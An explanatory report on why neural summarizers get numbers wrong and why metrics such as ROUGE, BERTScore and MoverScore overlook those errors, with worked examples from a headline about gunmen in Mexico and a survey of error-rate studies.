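# Numerical errors in abstractive summarization: causes and measurement

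## How neural summarizers write headlines and numbers

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main content. Neural networks now do this fluently, but they sometimes get the numbers wrong. A summary may report more deaths, or a larger sum of money, than the article does. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, chose to study invented quantities partly because a reader may not notice one unless it is wildly off. Both the errors and the difficulty of measuring them stem from how these models produce text. In what follows, the source is the article or document that a model summarizes, and the reference is the human-written summary or headline used to train the model and score its output.

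### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive system selects sentences or phrases from the source and joins them, while an abstractive system composes new text. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, define both systems as searching for the highest-scoring word sequence, but the extractive system can only use words from the source, while the abstractive system can use any words in its vocabulary.

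An extractive summarizer can output only numerals that occur in the source, though it may still put one in the wrong context. An abstractive summarizer can generate a total that does not appear in the source, which a summary sometimes needs, but it can just as easily generate a figure that the source does not support.

Neural abstractive summarization began with headline generation, according to *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018). The models of Rush and colleagues learned from about four million news articles to produce a headline from the article's first sentence alone, which is closer to paraphrasing a sentence than to summarizing a story. Their headlines contained no actual figures because the script that prepared the data replaced every digit with #, so that "35 killed" became "## killed", according to *Faithful to the Original* (2017). A model could learn from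 such data that a two-digit number belongs before "killed", but not which number.

### From the article to the next token

Much of the detailed evidence on numerical errors comes from encoder-decoder models, networks in which an encoder turns the source into vectors and a decoder writes the summary. The relevant ones follow the Transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*.

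A summarizer first splits text into tokens, the units that the model processes. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) provided a widely used method for this, byte pair encoding, in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats this many thousands of times. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several; in their toy example, "lower" becomes "low" plus "er". Numbers go through the same procedure, so a common numeral may be a single token while a rarer one is split into several.

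Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model has learned for it. The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention adds to every vector a weighted average taken over the whole source. The vector for "19" in "killing 19 men" can therefore include information about "killing", "men" and any other part of the article that receives weight. The encoder outputs one of these updated vectors for each source token.

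The decoder writes from left to right, one token at a time. At each step it first attends to the tokens it has already written and then to the source. For the second of these it forms a query vector q from the summary so far, and compares it with a key vector k for every source position:

weight on position i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors and the sum runs over all source positions m, so the weights add up to one. The decoder uses these weights to average the source's value vectors, which the model also computes from the encoder's output. A final layer turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

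This procedure does not treat numerals as quantities. The decoder writes "19" by giving that token a high probability, as it would for "gunmen", and heavy attention to "19" in the source makes this easier. If the correct figure is the sum of two others, the layers must have learned to produce the token for the sum, because attention takes a weighted average of token vectors, which does not add the numbers they represent.

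A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to choose which sequence to output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial summaries, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the few with the highest total probability. As an invented example, suppose that after "Mexico Gunmen Kill" a model gives "19" a probability of 0.40 and "35" a probability of 0.25. The headline ends after "19" with probability 0.5, since a phrase about the place might follow, and after "35" with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding outputs 19. Beam search compares 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 with 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and outputs 35. With other figures, beam search could replace a correct number with a wrong one, because it compares only probabilities.

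### What the training objective rewards

These probabilities come from training on pairs of sources and references. The standard objective, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) write out in *BRIO*, is to maximize the probability of the reference. For a source D and a reference with the tokens s₁ to sₗ, training adjusts the model so as to maximize

Σⱼ log p(sⱼ | D, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁)

with one term for each token of the reference. Treating each word as one token, the headline "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35" contributes a term for "Mexico", one for "Gunmen" given "Mexico", one for "Kill" given the first two, and one for "35" given all three, besides a term for the end of the headline.

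Every token's log probability has the same weight in the sum that training maximizes. If training doubles the probability of "35", the sum rises by log 2, about 0.69. It rises by the same amount if training doubles the probability of "Gunmen" where "Attackers" would have done as well. The weighting therefore ignores the fact that a wrong numeral changes the facts reported, while a wrong word may be a harmless synonym.

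The training objective also does not account for how far a wrong number is from the right one. When the reference token is "35", the loss for that token depends only on the probability the model gives to "35". The remaining probability can go to "36", "19" or "banana" without changing the loss. Label smoothing, a common refinement, does not change this, because it moves a small part of the target probability from the reference token to all other tokens equally, however close they are to the right number. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) sets the smoothing parameter at 0.1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each of the other tokens would receive about three millionths of the target probability.

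A difference between training and use can also affect numbers. In training, the decoder predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the reference, but in use it continues from its own earlier output. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting risk, called exposure bias: once the output no longer resembles the reference, later predictions may get worse. Once the decoder has written a figure, it continues with words that are probable after that figure.

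### BART, T5, Pegasus, BRIO and their successors

Before any of this, developers pre-train a modern summarizer on large amounts of ordinary text. The main models differ mostly in their pre-training tasks.

- BART, from Lewis and colleagues, learns to restore documents in which stretches of text are missing and the sentences are out of order.
- T5, which Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) presented in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, learns to fill in missing spans and casts every task, summarization included, as turning one text into another.
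- Pegasus, from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, learns to regenerate whole sentences that overlap strongly with the rest of their document, as a rehearsal for summarizing.
- BRIO, from Liu and colleagues, starts from a trained summarizer such as BART and adds a second objective, which rewards the model for giving better candidate summaries higher probability.

BRIO was designed to address a weakness in the objective described above. Liu and colleagues took pairs of BART's own candidate summaries, one with a high ROUGE score and one with a low score, and found that BART gave the higher-scoring one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely above chance. Their method raised this to 79.6%. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with its reference. BRIO's added objective ranks candidates by ROUGE, so it is no more sensitive to a wrong number than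 ROUGE is.

BART's summaries were already fluent enough for a wrong figure to go unnoticed. Lewis and colleagues printed sample summaries beside excerpts from their sources and judged the output fluent and generally accurate. In one excerpt, a power cut was due to affect "nearly 800 thousand customers", but BART's summary has "millions of customers". The full article may have contained a larger figure, but nothing in the printed excerpt supports the change. Lewis and colleagues point out an unsupported claim in another sample, that a study appeared in the journal *Science*, but don't mention the changed customer figure.

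Decoder-only language models, such as GPT, have no separate encoder. They treat the article and its summary as one sequence and generate the summary token by token. Early users obtained summaries by placing "TL;DR:" after an article. In these models, a token can usually attend only to earlier ones, so the vector for a number near the top of an article contains no information about the text that follows, although the summary's tokens can attend to the whole article. Raffel and colleagues compared decoder-only and encoder-decoder models using equal compute. The encoder-decoder model did better on news summarization, with a ROUGE score of 19.2 against 17.9, but had twice as many parameters.

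As models grew, the preferred design changed, and in 2026 large decoder-only models do most summarization, as one of the many tasks a general assistant handles. Research on numbers has also turned to these models. *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales* (2025), for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as a teacher for other language models. The basic next-token objective has the same form in encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, with one equally weighted term per token.

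### Three datasets

CNN/DailyMail pairs about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 *Daily Mail* articles with the bullet points their publishers added. The summaries stay close to their sources. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) reports that about 17% of the words in the summaries do not occur in the article.

Narayan and colleagues built XSum to discourage copying. It holds 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, using the introductory sentence of each as the reference summary and the rest as the source. In the summaries, 36% of the words do not appear in the source. The references average 23 words, so a numeral that forms one token contributes about one in 24 terms of the training objective for that summary. Zhao and colleagues found at least one quantity, counting dates, in 55% of the source-summary pairs.

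NumHG is the only one of the three that is about numbers. For it, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 27,746 articles from the news site Newser whose headlines contain exactly one numeral, and had annotators record how that numeral follows from the article. The articles average about 190 words and contain 13.7 numbers each, so a headline generator typically has about a dozen wrong numbers it could copy, besides any it might invent.

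### The running example: gunmen in Mexico

One NumHG article shows what the choice looks like. It reports an attack on a drug rehabilitation centre in Chihuahua city and a second attack in Ciudad Madero, and adds background on drug violence in Mexico. Its opening alone contains these figures, besides a mention of two of the country's six major drug cartels:

| Numeral in the article | What it counts |
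|---|---|
| at least 30 | gunmen who attacked the rehabilitation centre |
| 19 | men killed in that attack |
| four | people wounded in that attack |
| 16 | people killed in the second attack |
| 55 | bodies discovered weeks earlier in an abandoned silver mine |
| more than 60 | people killed in mass shootings at rehab clinics in a little under two years |

The reference headline is "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35". The figure 35 is the sum of 19 and 16 and does not appear in this passage.

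The headline "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35" would be just as grammatical with 16, 19, 55 or 60 in place of 35. Each version would also be plausible, since the article reports tolls of all these sizes. The figures differ in what they count: 19 and 16 each leave out one of the two attacks, 55 is the number of bodies in a mine, and the 60 or more died over nearly two years. After writing "Mexico Gunmen Kill", a decoder must capture these differences in the probability of a single token. The source text makes the wrong figures more likely, because "19" comes right after "killing" and "35" does not appear at all.

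A reader who sees only the headline cannot catch the error. More generally, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) write in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that unsupported text looks natural and is hard to spot at first glance.

Real models do use different numbers for the same story. The first version of *NumHG* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) prints the headlines that five models wrote for a story about a 70-year-old man who vanished from an Australian town of 11 people. All five would pass as headlines. BART, Pegasus and BRIO used 11, T5 used the man's age, and Season, a BART variant that estimates how informative each source sentence is, used no number.

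## What counts as a numerical error

The five headlines about the missing man in Australia give different numbers, but all of the numbers come from the story, so choosing between them is a matter of news judgement. To call a generated number an error, we have to specify whether it should agree with the source document, real-world facts or the reference summary.

### Three standards for one number

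A number is faithful if the source states the quantity or if the quantity follows from the source by a legitimate operation, such as adding the tolls of two separate attacks. A number is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source mentions it. It matches the reference if the human-written summary has the same number.

A number can be correct by one of these standards and wrong by another. To extend the Mexican example with an invented detail, suppose one of the people wounded at the rehabilitation centre dies a day after the article appears. "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35" is still faithful and matches the reference, but it is no longer factual. "Mexico Gunmen Kill 36" is factual, but a summarizer that has only the article has no basis for it.

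The number in a reference summary can differ from the number in the source. *SemEval-2024 Task 7* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which systems had to fill in the missing number in a headline about a record car auction. The journalist had written $34.7 million, while the article gave the figure as 34.65. The systems' answers included 34.65, 34.6 and 38.0. The journalist's number was the standard, and none of these matches it, although Chen and colleagues accept that some of the answers may still be correct.

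| Number | Source supports it | True of the world | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 killed, after the later death | yes | no | yes |
| 36 killed, after the later death | no | yes | no |
| $34.65 million for the car | yes | yes, if the article is right | no |

Newspaper readers want factual numbers, but a developer can fairly hold a summarizer only to faithfulness, because the model received only the article. Chen and colleagues reason that the number a journalist selects should be the most informative. Agreement with the reference mainly tests which number the model chose, so a mismatch can mean a different choice, different rounding or a real error. A match does not guarantee faithfulness, since some references contain numbers that their articles do not support.

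Researchers use the word "factual" inconsistently. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, define factuality as agreement with the world but then use the article as the standard for what is true, so their "factual errors" are failures of faithfulness to the article. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *AraHalluEval*, a study of language models writing Arabic, define factual errors as departures from real-world facts, yet their annotators checked the summaries against the original articles. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combine nine annotated datasets, one of which has a separate label, "factual hallucination", for content that is true but missing from the source.

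In this report, a numerical error is a number in a summary that the source does not support. Studies differ on whether dates count as numbers, which affects their totals. Zhao and colleagues include dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals and cardinal numbers. Leaving out dates excludes the most common kind of quantity in XSum, where 29% of the reference summaries contain a date, 25% a cardinal number, 4% a sum of money and 1% a percentage.

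### Kinds of error

A quantity consists of a numeral, a unit and the thing it measures, and often comes with a qualifier such as "at least" or a preposition such as "by". A summary can get any of these wrong. The table shows six kinds of error in made-up headlines for the Mexican article.

| Kind of error | Headline | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Mexico Gunmen Kill 42 | The article has no toll of 42 and no tolls that add up to it |
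| Number from another event or object | Mexico Gunmen Kill 55 | 55 is the number of bodies in the silver mine |
| Miscalculation | Mexico Gunmen Kill 34 | 19 + 16 = 35 |
| Wrong precision | 61 Killed at Mexican Rehab Clinics | The article has only "more than 60" |
| Wrong unit or scale | Over 60 Killed at Mexican Rehab Clinics in Two Months | The period is nearly two years |
| Wrong relation | Killings at Mexican Rehab Clinics Rise by Over 60 | The figure is a total, not an increase |

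Many papers use a coarser division: an error is extrinsic if the content does not occur in the source, and intrinsic if the summary misuses or contradicts content that does. Inventing a number is therefore an extrinsic error, while intrinsic errors include using the source's number for one event to describe another and adding up numbers from the source incorrectly.

Even strong systems can struggle to avoid taking a number from the wrong object. Chen and colleagues describe an article about a dying woman who asks a friend to raise her six children. The headline calls the friend a "Mother of 3" because she already has three children of her own. With the 3 blanked out, three of four systems answered 6 and the other answered 7. In another article, a pregnant 66-year-old says she feels 39 on some days. All the systems put 39 in the headline instead of her real age.

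Numbers taken from the wrong object can look like miscalculations. "Mexico Gunmen Kill 23" would result from adding the 19 dead and the four wounded at the rehabilitation centre. The addition is correct, but the wounded do not belong in a count of the dead. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, so it makes more sense to class 23 as a number from the wrong object.

Errors of unit and scale may be more typical of people than of language models. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) applies a classification of human errors to 245 wrong answers from language models on a Japanese question set and 375 wrong numerical answers from HaluEval, a collection of deliberately induced errors. Only one of these answers was classified as a digit error, a unit or period error, or a wrong conversion of Japanese characters. In HaluEval, most of the wrong numbers had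 as many digits as the right ones, which would make them harder to notice. However, these were answers to questions, and summarizers do make errors of scale. BART appears to have made one when it changed "nearly 800 thousand customers" to "millions".

### Leaving a number out

A summary that leaves out a number makes no false claim about it. Season's headline for the Australian story had no number, so it had no numerical error.

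Some scoring schemes treat omissions and errors alike. In Chen and colleagues' human evaluation, a headline earned two points for fully accurate numbers, one for partly accurate numbers, and none for completely wrong or missing numbers. This suits a task whose purpose is to produce a number. But a low score can mean either that a system misinforms its readers or that it merely tells them less.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, argue that an omission can itself make a summary unfaithful. In their example, a bank reports revenue of $42.4 billion and sets aside $1.5 billion for bad loans because it fears a recession. A summary that gives the revenue but not the $1.5 billion could well mislead an investor, yet it gets a perfect score from MiniCheck, a model that checks whether each summary sentence follows from the source.

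It is still better to count omissions separately. Anyone with the source can check a number in the summary, but deciding which missing number should have been there requires judging what matters to the reader. The two counts also need to appear together. A system that never writes a number makes no numerical errors, so an error rate means little without the number of quantities the system attempted.

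### Four hard cases

Zhao and colleagues print a summary of an article about a volcanic eruption in Indonesia. The article mentions that the same volcano killed more than a dozen people in 2014 and that rescuers are looking for more victims of the new eruption. According to the summary, the new eruption killed "at least 11 people" and injured at least 20 others, and more than 20 are missing.

Zhao and colleagues trace the death toll of 11 to the 2014 eruption. If they are right, the model took the figure from another event and also changed it, since "more than a dozen" means at least 13. A judge could just as well call the 11 an invention. Nothing in the passage corresponds to the figures for the injured and missing. The numbers are clearly unsupported, but it is unclear which kind of error the death toll is.

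A British article reports that a tax on insurance premiums will rise from 6% to 9.5%. One summary states that car insurance premiums will increase "by 9.5%". The number is copied correctly, but it is the new tax rate, and the tax rises by only 3.5 percentage points. The summary also applies the figure to the premiums instead of the tax. A policy that costs £100 before tax would go from £106 to £109.50, an increase of about 3.3%, so the summary's figure is nearly three times the actual increase.

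In a small study by Zhao and colleagues, three volunteers compared this summary with one that had "by 9%", and all three found "by 9.5%" more faithful. They may still have considered it unfaithful, since they could choose one summary and call both unfaithful. The number 9.5 does at least occur in the article, so a test that looks only for the numeral would accept a badly misleading claim.

According to another article, shares in the bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair "fell more than 5%", but the summary gives the fall as 6%. A fall of 6% is compatible with the article, but so are falls of 5.2% and 7%, and nothing in the passage favours any one of them. Compatibility is not enough for support, so 6% is an error of precision, because the summary gives an exact figure where the source gives only a lower limit. The volunteers preferred 6% to a rival summary's 7%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this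 to 6% being closer to 5%, but that does not make either number faithful.

A summary that gives the price in the car auction article as $34.65 million is faithful by definition, because the article contains that figure. The reference figure of $34.7 million is also faithful if rounding is allowed, since it differs by only $50,000, or about 0.14%. The answer $34.6 million is equally close, but the convention is to round a final 5 up. A strict judge would therefore call it a rounding error, and a lenient one would accept it as an approximation, but both would reject $38.0 million.

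### A decision procedure

These cases suggest an order in which to check a number.

1. Write out the whole claim: the numeral, its unit, what it measures, the event and period it belongs to, and any qualifier or preposition, such as "at least", "by" or "to".
2. Find what the source contains about that same thing. If it neither states a value nor provides the means to derive one, the number is an error. It comes from another event or object if the source uses it for something else, and otherwise it is an invention.
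3. If the source does provide a value or the means to derive one, work out the value and compare. If they differ by more than acceptable rounding, look for the cause: a wrong input, a wrong calculation or a wrong scale.
4. Compare the unit, the qualifier and the relation. A matching numeral does not excuse a mismatch here.
5. Record important numbers that the summary leaves out, but do not add them to the errors.

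Competent judges would still disagree about some cases. How much rounding is acceptable depends on the use. For example, 34.7 is fine in a headline but may not be in a set of accounts. Judges may also differ on what a short headline implies. "Mexico Gunmen Kill 19" is true of the attack on the rehabilitation centre, but many readers would take 19 for the day's total. A third source of disagreement is how much a judge may infer. As an example of a hallucinated quantity, Zhao and colleagues list a summary in which talks with junior doctors "have been extended for a second day". In the article, the two sides are negotiating "until Wednesday", so whether there is a second day depends on when the talks began.

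In their study, the three volunteers each compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three chose the same summary in 19 pairs, where chance alone would have produced about nine, and they disagreed on the other 18. In 21 of the 37 pairs, at least two of the three considered both summaries equally unfaithful, so much of the disagreement may have been over which of two wrong numbers was less wrong.

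Larger studies of all kinds of errors suggest that people agree more easily on whether something is an error than on its type. Pagnoni and colleagues had three people judge each of 4,942 summary sentences and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. Among the sentences that all three rejected, it was 0.39 on the type of error. Different teams can also disagree on whether a summary contains an error at all. When Tang and colleagues merged their nine datasets, they found 100 summaries that different teams had given contradictory labels.

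### How common numerical errors are

Errors of all kinds were common in the most studied models. Pagnoni and colleagues collected 2,250 summaries from older systems and from BART. They found at least one error in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries. BART, which they tested only on CNN/DailyMail, made errors in 27% of its summaries.

FRANK, the resulting dataset, has no category for numerical errors, so it is harder to tell how many of these errors involve numbers. A wrong year is a "circumstance error", a category that also includes wrong places. A wrong death toll could be an "entity error", which covers the attributes of the people or things involved. An invented figure may go under "out of article error". The combined datasets of Tang and colleagues have no category for numbers either. In those datasets, about half of all errors on CNN/DailyMail and 70% on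 XSum are extrinsic, but numerical errors may not follow the same pattern.

In *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), two annotators applied FRANK's categories to 100 T5 summaries from each of two datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Wu and colleagues note that circumstance errors are mainly numerical, so their share gives a rough figure for numerical errors. The annotators found an average of 27 circumstance errors among 103.5 errors on XSum (26%) and 14.5 among 30 on CNN/DailyMail (48%).

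T5 made about half as many circumstance errors per summary on CNN/DailyMail as on XSum, so their larger share on CNN/DailyMail does not mean that it handled numbers worse there. The share is larger because errors of other kinds fell more steeply, from 76.5 to 15.5. More than half of that drop came from out-of-article errors, which fell from 35 to 0.5. Both shares are rough measures of numerical errors because they include wrong places, which raises them, and leave out invented numbers that the annotators put in other categories, which lowers them.

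Katwe and colleagues compare errors across subject areas. They divide the errors into those concerning entities, relations and quantities, and report the share of each type in summaries of 200 articles per area.

| Area | Average quantities per source | Quantity errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| News | 3.2 | 19.3% |
| Medical | 8.7 | 19.8% |
| Legal | 5.1 | 17.5% |
| Financial | 11.4 | 39.2% |

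Quantity errors make up twice as large a share in financial text as in news. The greater density of numbers in financial text may explain part of this difference but cannot explain all of it, because medical texts have nearly three times as many quantities as news and almost the same share of quantity errors. The financial texts are CNN and *Daily Mail* articles on financial subjects, so the result may not apply to company accounts.

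The 39.2% also warrants caution because Katwe and colleagues do not describe how they counted the errors. For one of their five sets of summaries, they took human references and deliberately swapped numbers and reversed relations. If the count includes that set, some of the quantity errors are the researchers' own, and texts full of numbers offer more opportunities for swaps. The figures are also shares of errors, so they do not measure how often a financial summary contains a wrong number.

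Alansari and Luqman provide error rates for large language models. They had 12 models summarize 100 Arabic news articles and counted "value errors", which include wrong dates and ages. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 0.01 per summary, or one in the whole set. OpenAI's o3 made 0.05, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made 0.04, and Fanar, a smaller model built for Arabic, had the highest rate at 0.25. Across all the models, value errors make up about 19% of the errors that the study classes as factual. That is close to the share that Katwe and colleagues found in news, although the categories differ. With 100 articles, chance could easily explain the gap between one error and five, but not the gap between one and 25. In 2025, then, the best models rarely got a number wrong in a short news summary, but weaker ones still often did.

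Studies of AI assistants answering questions about the news are larger, but reveal less about numerical errors. The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* (2025), 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. That figure combines incorrect statements, numbers and dates, so at most 19% of those answers introduced a wrong number. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) then extended the research to 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Its main finding, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is that assistants routinely misrepresent the news in every language tested, but this covers errors of all kinds. In both studies, the assistants answered questions rather than summarizing a given article, so a wrong number could also come from a poor choice of source.

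## Why ROUGE and similarity scores overlook wrong numbers

Counting numerical errors by hand means checking every summary against its source, which is slow and expensive, so most researchers compare summarizers with automatic scores instead. Three common ones, ROUGE, BERTScore and MoverScore, measure how closely a generated summary resembles a reference summary, without using the source.

### Shared words

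Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 as a family of scores. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with its reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

In their basic form these scores measure recall, the share of the reference that the summary reproduces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives the variant that balances recall (R) with precision (P), the share of the summary that occurs in the reference:

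P = m / c,  R = m / r,  F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (c + r)

For ROUGE-1, m is the number of shared words, c is the number of words in the generated summary, and r is the number in the reference. For ROUGE-2, m, c and r are the corresponding counts of adjacent word pairs. For ROUGE-L, m is the length of the longest common subsequence, and c and r are the same as for ROUGE-1.

The reference "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35" has four words and three pairs of adjacent words. "Mexico Gunmen Kill 19" has the wrong number but shares three words with the reference, in the same order, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. It also shares two pairs, so its ROUGE-2 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. "35 Slain in Mexican Drug Violence" has the right number but scores lower because "35" is the only word it shares with the reference. Its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 1 / (6 + 4) = 0.20 and its ROUGE-2 is 0.

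| Headline | Number | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico Gunmen Kill 19 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mexico Gunmen Kill Dozens | vague but true | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mexico Attackers Kill 35 | right | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Mexico Gunmen Kill | missing | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 35 Gunmen Kill in Mexico | attached to the wrong thing | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 35 Slain in Mexican Drug Violence | right | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

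In a headline that ends with the death toll, replacing "Gunmen" with "Attackers" lowers the ROUGE-1 score as much as getting the toll wrong. It lowers the ROUGE-2 score more, because ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and "Gunmen" belongs to two pairs while the final number belongs to only one.

The headline "35 Gunmen Kill in Mexico" gets the highest ROUGE-1 score in the table, although 35 is the number of dead, not the number of killers. ROUGE-1 ignores word order. In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026), shuffling the words of a summary left its ROUGE-1 score unchanged. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L penalize this headline, but they would also penalize a reordering that kept the meaning.

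If a headline of n words differs from its reference in one word, n − 1 words match and ROUGE-1 is (n − 1)/n. The wrong word lowers the score by 1/n, whether it is 36 or 9999. The drop is 0.10 for a ten-word headline and about 0.04 for a 23-word summary, the average length of an XSum reference.

A larger error can even lower the score less. Common implementations of ROUGE split words at punctuation, so "35,000" becomes "35" and "000". "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35,000" then shares four words with the reference and has a ROUGE-1 of 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89, even though the toll is a thousand times too high.

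Averaging over a test set further reduces the penalty for a wrong number. Suppose two models write ten-word headlines that are otherwise equally close to the references, but one model gets the number wrong in an additional tenth of the headlines. That model's average ROUGE-1 will be lower by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or one point on the usual 0–100 scale. A slight difference in wording between the models could easily hide this gap.

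"35 Slain in Mexican Drug Violence" scores low partly because it is compared with only one reference. ROUGE can compare a summary with several references, and another journalist might have written "slain". But large datasets such as CNN/DailyMail have only one reference per article, as Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019) point out in *MoverScore*.

### Token vectors

BERTScore was meant to solve the problem of synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matching with a comparison of vectors from BERT, a Transformer encoder that learned to predict hidden words from their context. The procedure converts every token of the reference and the summary into a vector, then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. For a reference with r tokens, recall is

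R = (1/r) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where xᵢ is the vector of the i-th reference token, yⱼ is the vector of the j-th summary token, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Precision is the same average taken over the summary's tokens, and F1 combines the two as before.

BERTScore can give "Slain" credit for its similarity to "Kill", but it also gives "19" credit for its similarity to "35". BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and either number could fill the gap in "Gunmen Kill ___", so this training does little to push their vectors apart. Each vector also reflects the surrounding words, which are identical in these two headlines. If the cosine between "19" and "35" were 0.9 and the other three words matched perfectly, BERTScore would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.975. The wrong number would lower the score by a tenth as much as it lowers ROUGE-1.

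BERTScore can optionally give rare tokens more weight, which could make numbers count for more, but this changes little if the vectors are close. Doubling the weight of the number in the example lowers the score only to (3 + 2 × 0.9)/5 = 0.96. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that weighting sometimes helped slightly and sometimes not at all, and left it out of most of their experiments.

MoverScore, from Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, measures the least effort needed to turn one text into the other. Each word (or short phrase) has a weight, and the weights in each text add up to one. If Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of word i in the summary and word j in the reference, and Fᵢⱼ is the weight moved from i to j, the distance between the texts is

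min Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

subject to the condition that all the weight leaves the summary's words and that each reference word receives exactly its own weight. A smaller distance means a higher score. Unlike BERTScore, this method can split one word's weight among several others, and it can't match every word to the same partner. In the Mexican example with equal weights, "19" has a quarter of the weight and must move it to "35", the only word without a match. The cost is a quarter of the distance between the two vectors, which is small if BERT places the numbers close together.

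Vector-based scores are better than ROUGE at matching different ways of writing the same number. ROUGE treats "35" and "thirty-five" as unrelated, whereas *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that BERTScore and MoverScore are fairly robust when digits become words. But they don't recognize every equivalent form. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues ranked 560 translations by similarity to their references, using human judgement and BERTScore separately. A translation that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5ft 11in ranked 124th by human judgement and 551st by BERTScore. Another that changed "Monday night" to "the night of Tuesday" ranked 413th by human judgement and 135th by BERTScore. Other differences in wording also affected these ranks, but Zhang, Kishore and colleagues concluded that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors.

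### Tests with altered facts and numbers

A more direct test is to take a correct text, change its facts, and see how far the score falls. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make every sentence of human-written film summaries inaccurate by replacing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L fell from 100 to 81.61 and BERTScore from 100 to 92.15. Their factuality score, which splits a summary into small claims and checks each against the script, fell from 95.42 to 40.81.

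Adding an error to every sentence of a human summary lowered its ROUGE-L by 18 points, but it still scored far higher on both ROUGE-L and BERTScore than an ordinary GPT-4o-mini summary in the same study. The GPT-4o-mini summary scored only 12.68 on ROUGE-L and 60.01 on BERTScore, although its factuality score was 81.05. Both metrics therefore depended much more on the original wording than on the facts. The errors covered all kinds of facts, so the test does not isolate numbers.

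*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study called GO FIGURE, which inserted increasing numbers of errors into reference summaries and tested ten scores. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were often invalid as measures of factuality, and sometimes rose as the errors increased. The paper also cites a comparison on 11 human-annotated datasets in which BERTScore and word overlap performed much worse than entailment checkers, which are models trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

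The most detailed test of numbers alone is *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which changed numbers in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media but kept the rest of each sentence the same. BERTScore gave a similarity of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20%.

That 0.97 needs some context, because raw BERTScores occupy a narrow range. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest rescaling them so that randomly paired sentences score about zero:

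rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is the average score of random pairs. Their raw and rescaled scores for translations into English imply that b is about 0.83 for the English model they recommend. With that baseline, 0.97 becomes about 0.82. This makes the gap between 2% and 20% easier to see, but a tenfold error still leaves most of the score intact. *DEMETR* (2022), a study of translation scores, likewise found that most errors lower BERTScore only slightly in absolute terms, but that many of these drops are fairly large relative to the score's range.

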